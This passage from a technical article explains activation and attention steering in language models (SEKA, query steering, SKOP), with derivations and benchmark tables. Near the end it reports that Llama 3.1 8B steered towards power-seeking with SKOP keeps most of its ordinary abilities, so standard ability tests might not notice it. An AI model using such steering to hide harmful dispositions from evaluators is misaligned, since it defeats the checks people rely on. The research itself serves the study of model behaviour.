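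SEKA requires tuning up to four settings for each model and task. A variant called AdaSEKA requires only two. It learns directions from four datasets and blends them to suit the last query in the prompt. Gemma 3 4B's pronoun score was 93.6 with AdaSEKA, compared with 81.1 with SEKA, but AdaSEKA added 0.27 seconds per prompt.

### Whether SEKA edits keys before or after rotation

SEKA's success seems to conflict with Pustovit's finding that key edits ruin a model's output. Pustovit blamed rotary position embeddings, but Li and colleagues tested SEKA on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, which also use them. So it matters whether SEKA edits a key before or after its rotation.

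Li and colleagues don't mention rotation, but their pseudocode weakly suggests that SEKA edits unrotated keys. The pseudocode arranges the keys by prompt, token, head and entry, which is the order common programs use just before they rotate the keys and often change afterwards.

The method would make more sense with keys taken before rotation. The question about the portfolio manager has ten words and the one about the climate model has six, so "capital" appears about four tokens later in the positive prompt. If the researchers recorded rotated keys, the keys for the two prompts would differ partly because of this shift in position, which would affect both the directions that SEKA learns and the heads it selects. The directions would also be harder to learn, since Krishnan and Schulz found that rotation spreads the keys' structure over more directions. When they used the same number of directions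 before and after rotation, the gap between the two grew even larger, which confirmed that rotation was responsible.

In either case, SEKA avoids the problem of moving an edit between positions because it calculates each change from the token's own key and adds it to that same key. Pustovit added differences from other texts, which may have come from other positions. SEKA also edits only the highlighted tokens in selected heads while the model is processing the prompt, so later layers can respond to the change.

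These results rule out the broad claim that keys can't be edited, but they don't show whether rotation or softmax caused Pustovit's failure. The tuned gains offer some support for softmax. On CounterFact, which tests only the next token, the best settings for the three Qwen3 models enlarged the chosen part of the key by 78% to 121%. On the pronoun task, where the model writes a whole passage, they enlarged it by only 8% to 10%. We would expect this if large key edits distort attention too much for sustained writing, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

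The best gain for Gemma 3 12B on the pronoun task was negative, which shrinks the key. Shrinking it may still have increased attention to the instruction if the scores were below zero.

### How a steered query changes attention

Query steering adds the same vector to the query of every new token, rather than highlighting particular tokens. Researchers compute the vector as in CAA, but from queries. Torop and colleagues found query steering effective, but it can damage a model's other abilities. Luo and colleagues traced much of the damage to how the vector redistributes attention.

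Let *q* be the query, *r* the steering vector, λ the steering strength and $k_j$ the key of token *j*. Multiplying out the new score gives:

$$\frac{(q+\lambda r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}=s_j+\delta_j,\qquad s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad \delta_j=\frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

If the added term $\delta_j$ is the same number *c* for every token, softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{s_j+c}}{\sum_m e^{s_m+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_j}}{e^{c}\sum_m e^{s_m}}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

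What matters for two tokens *j* and *m* is therefore the difference between their shifts:

$$\delta_j-\delta_m=\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt d}\,r\cdot(k_j-k_m)$$

In the "green tea is" example, the keys were (2, 1, 0, 0), (0, 3, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), and the scores were 2, 1 and 0. A steering vector of (1, 1, 1, −1) has a dot product of 3 with all three keys. At strength 2, it raises every score by 3, so the weights stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A vector of (0, 1, 0, 0) instead raises the scores by 1, 3 and 1, so the weight of "tea" rises to 0.71 and the weight of "green" falls to 0.26.

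The same analysis applies to steering at the input to the attention layer, which changes both queries and keys. Adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, so only the change to the query can redirect attention within that layer.

This derivation leaves out rotary position embeddings, although both models in the experiments use them. If the vector is added to a query at position *t* before rotation, the shift for a key at position *j* depends on $r\cdot R_{j-t}k_j$, and so on the distance between the two tokens. A shift that would be equal for all keys without rotation may therefore be unequal in practice. The shifts still cancel whenever they are equal after rotation.

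### Losing sight of the facts

Luo and colleagues found that in prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. They call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. A steering vector that matches the tail keys better than the focus keys moves attention from the focus to the tail, so the head passes on less of the information the model relied on.

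Luo and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 8B while steering it towards power-seeking. At strength 4, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases and at least 25 points in 10%, where a case is one head at one step.

The effect showed in the model's answers to GSM8K's arithmetic problems. One problem states that a pizza delivery costs $15 and asks for the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that the problem didn't give the cost of the pizza. On 100 problems with a steering strength of 5, it wrongly claimed in 11% of its answers that information was missing, which the unsteered model never did. Steering also lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%.

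An obvious remedy is to make the shifts equal for all tokens. To do this, the researchers recorded the keys from ordinary texts, subtracted their average, found the directions in which the keys varied most, and removed those directions from the steering vector. This protected the model's other abilities, but removing the directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variance almost eliminated the steering effect.

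The derivation explains the conflict: taking away the directions in which keys differ also takes away the vector's means of changing behaviour.

### Removing only the harmful part

SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), Luo and colleagues' solution, protects the balance between focus and tail tokens while letting attention move within each group. It starts by running the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary texts, which takes less than five minutes on one processor. In each head, the program finds the focus tokens, takes the difference between the keys of focus and tail tokens, and computes:

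$$\Sigma=\mathbb{E}\left[(k_{\text{focus}}-k_{\text{tail}})(k_{\text{focus}}-k_{\text{tail}})^{\top}\right]$$

The program then finds the strongest directions in Σ, enough to cover 90% of its total energy, and removes them from the steering vector.

Suppose a head has two focus tokens and two tail tokens, and the steering vector is (−1, 1). The focus and tail keys differ mainly in their first number, so SKOP sets the steering vector's first number to zero, leaving (0, 1). The table gives each key's dot product with the original and edited steering vectors.

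| Token | Key | With (−1, 1) | With (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus A | (5, 1) | −4 | 1 |
| Focus B | (5, 3) | −2 | 3 |
| Tail C | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Tail D | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |

The original vector favours both tail tokens over both focus tokens. The new vector raises the two groups equally on average, but it still favours B over A and D over C, so steering can still have an effect.

SKOP applies this correction only to the heads that need it most. It estimates each head's risk from how strongly the steering vector lines up with the differences between focus and tail keys:

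$$\text{risk}=\frac{r^{\top}\Sigma\,r}{\lVert r\rVert^{2}}$$

The riskiest 20% of heads get the corrected vector. The others, where steering rarely draws attention away from the focus tokens, keep the original.

### Steering with less damage

Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards four behaviours and tested it on four unrelated abilities. An AI judge scored the first three behaviours from 1 to 4, and the other figures are percentages. Each ability score is an average over the four kinds of steering.

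| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | CAA | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.49 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 2.79 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthful, informative answers | 46.1 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 66.3 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
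| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 27.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 14.0 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

Luo and colleagues report that SKOP does 5 to 7 times less damage than ordinary query steering and keeps over 95% of its effect on behaviour. The averages in this table suggest a larger reduction, by a factor of about eight, since the four abilities drop by 33 points with query steering and by 4 with SKOP. In a 9-billion-weight Gemma model, the same calculation gives a factor of about 4.6.

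The comparison probably overstates how much ordinary steering must damage a model's other abilities. The researchers chose each method's strength to maximise the behaviour, regardless of the effect on other abilities, and they applied CAA at every layer instead of the usual single layer. A developer who cared about accuracy would use a weaker setting. But SKOP also preserved abilities better than ordinary query steering when they tested a range of strengths, so the choice of strength can't account for the whole difference.

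SKOP might also have done less damage simply because it weakened the steering. To test this, the researchers compared it with two simpler changes to the same high-risk heads, using a steering strength of 4 for all three methods.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Truthful, informative answers | Average of common sense and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary query steering | 65.6 | 29.3 |
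| High-risk heads left unsteered | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| High-risk heads steered more weakly | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

In the weaker version, the steering vectors were as short as SKOP's but kept their original direction. They steered the model about as well as SKOP but did far more damage, so a vector's direction matters much more than its length.

In another test, the researchers split the vector for the high-risk heads into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes, then steered only those heads with each part. The kept part achieved 88% of the full vector's gain in truthful, informative answers and caused 21% of its loss in other abilities. The removed part achieved 20% of the gain and caused 63% of the loss.

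SKOP keeps a surprising amount of the effect, considering that removing a fifth of the key variance had nearly eliminated it. Luo and colleagues suspect, but haven't directly tested, that steering works mainly by moving attention from one focus token to another, which SKOP allows. These tokens receive most of the attention, so shifting it among them can change a head's output considerably.

The texts used to set up SKOP included 1,000 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, which was also one of the test benchmarks. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the results. When the researchers used only instructions, physical reasoning or reading passages, the model's average score on the four abilities was between 43% and 52%, compared with 55% with the mixed set and 27% with ordinary query steering.

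SKOP also reduces the loss of ability caused by steering a model towards harmful behaviour, so standard ability tests could easily miss the change. With ordinary query steering, a power-seeking model might be noticed because it fails simple arithmetic. In the test with 100 arithmetic problems, the SKOP version was almost as power-seeking as the ordinary version (2.43 against 2.50) and answered 70% correctly, only five points below the unsteered model.

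### Finding a fact in a long prompt

Losing attention on a few tokens should matter most when the answer depends on one sentence in a long text. Luo and colleagues tested this by hiding a fact in up to 16,000 tokens of other text and asking Llama 3.1 8B to retrieve it. At the same time, they steered the model to put its whole response in quotation marks.

| Prompt length | Correct format, query steering | Correct format, SKOP | Fact found, no steering | Fact found, query steering | Fact found, SKOP |
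|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 88.5% | 84.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 4,000 tokens | 65.5% | 79.8% | 99.8% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 53.8% | 76.5% | 98.3% | 81.7% | 92.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 36.4% | 71.6% | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% |

With short prompts, ordinary query steering controlled the format slightly better, and the model still found nearly every fact. As the prompts grew, both format control and retrieval got worse. This could be because longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens whose keys might happen to match the steering vector.

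SKOP did better, but at 16,000 tokens the model still found almost 10% fewer facts than without steering. The test covered only one model and one simple format, so we don't know whether SKOP could sustain a personality over a long document.

The method also does not carry over directly to steering in the residual stream, because correcting the steering vector's effect on the queries would leave its other effects in place.
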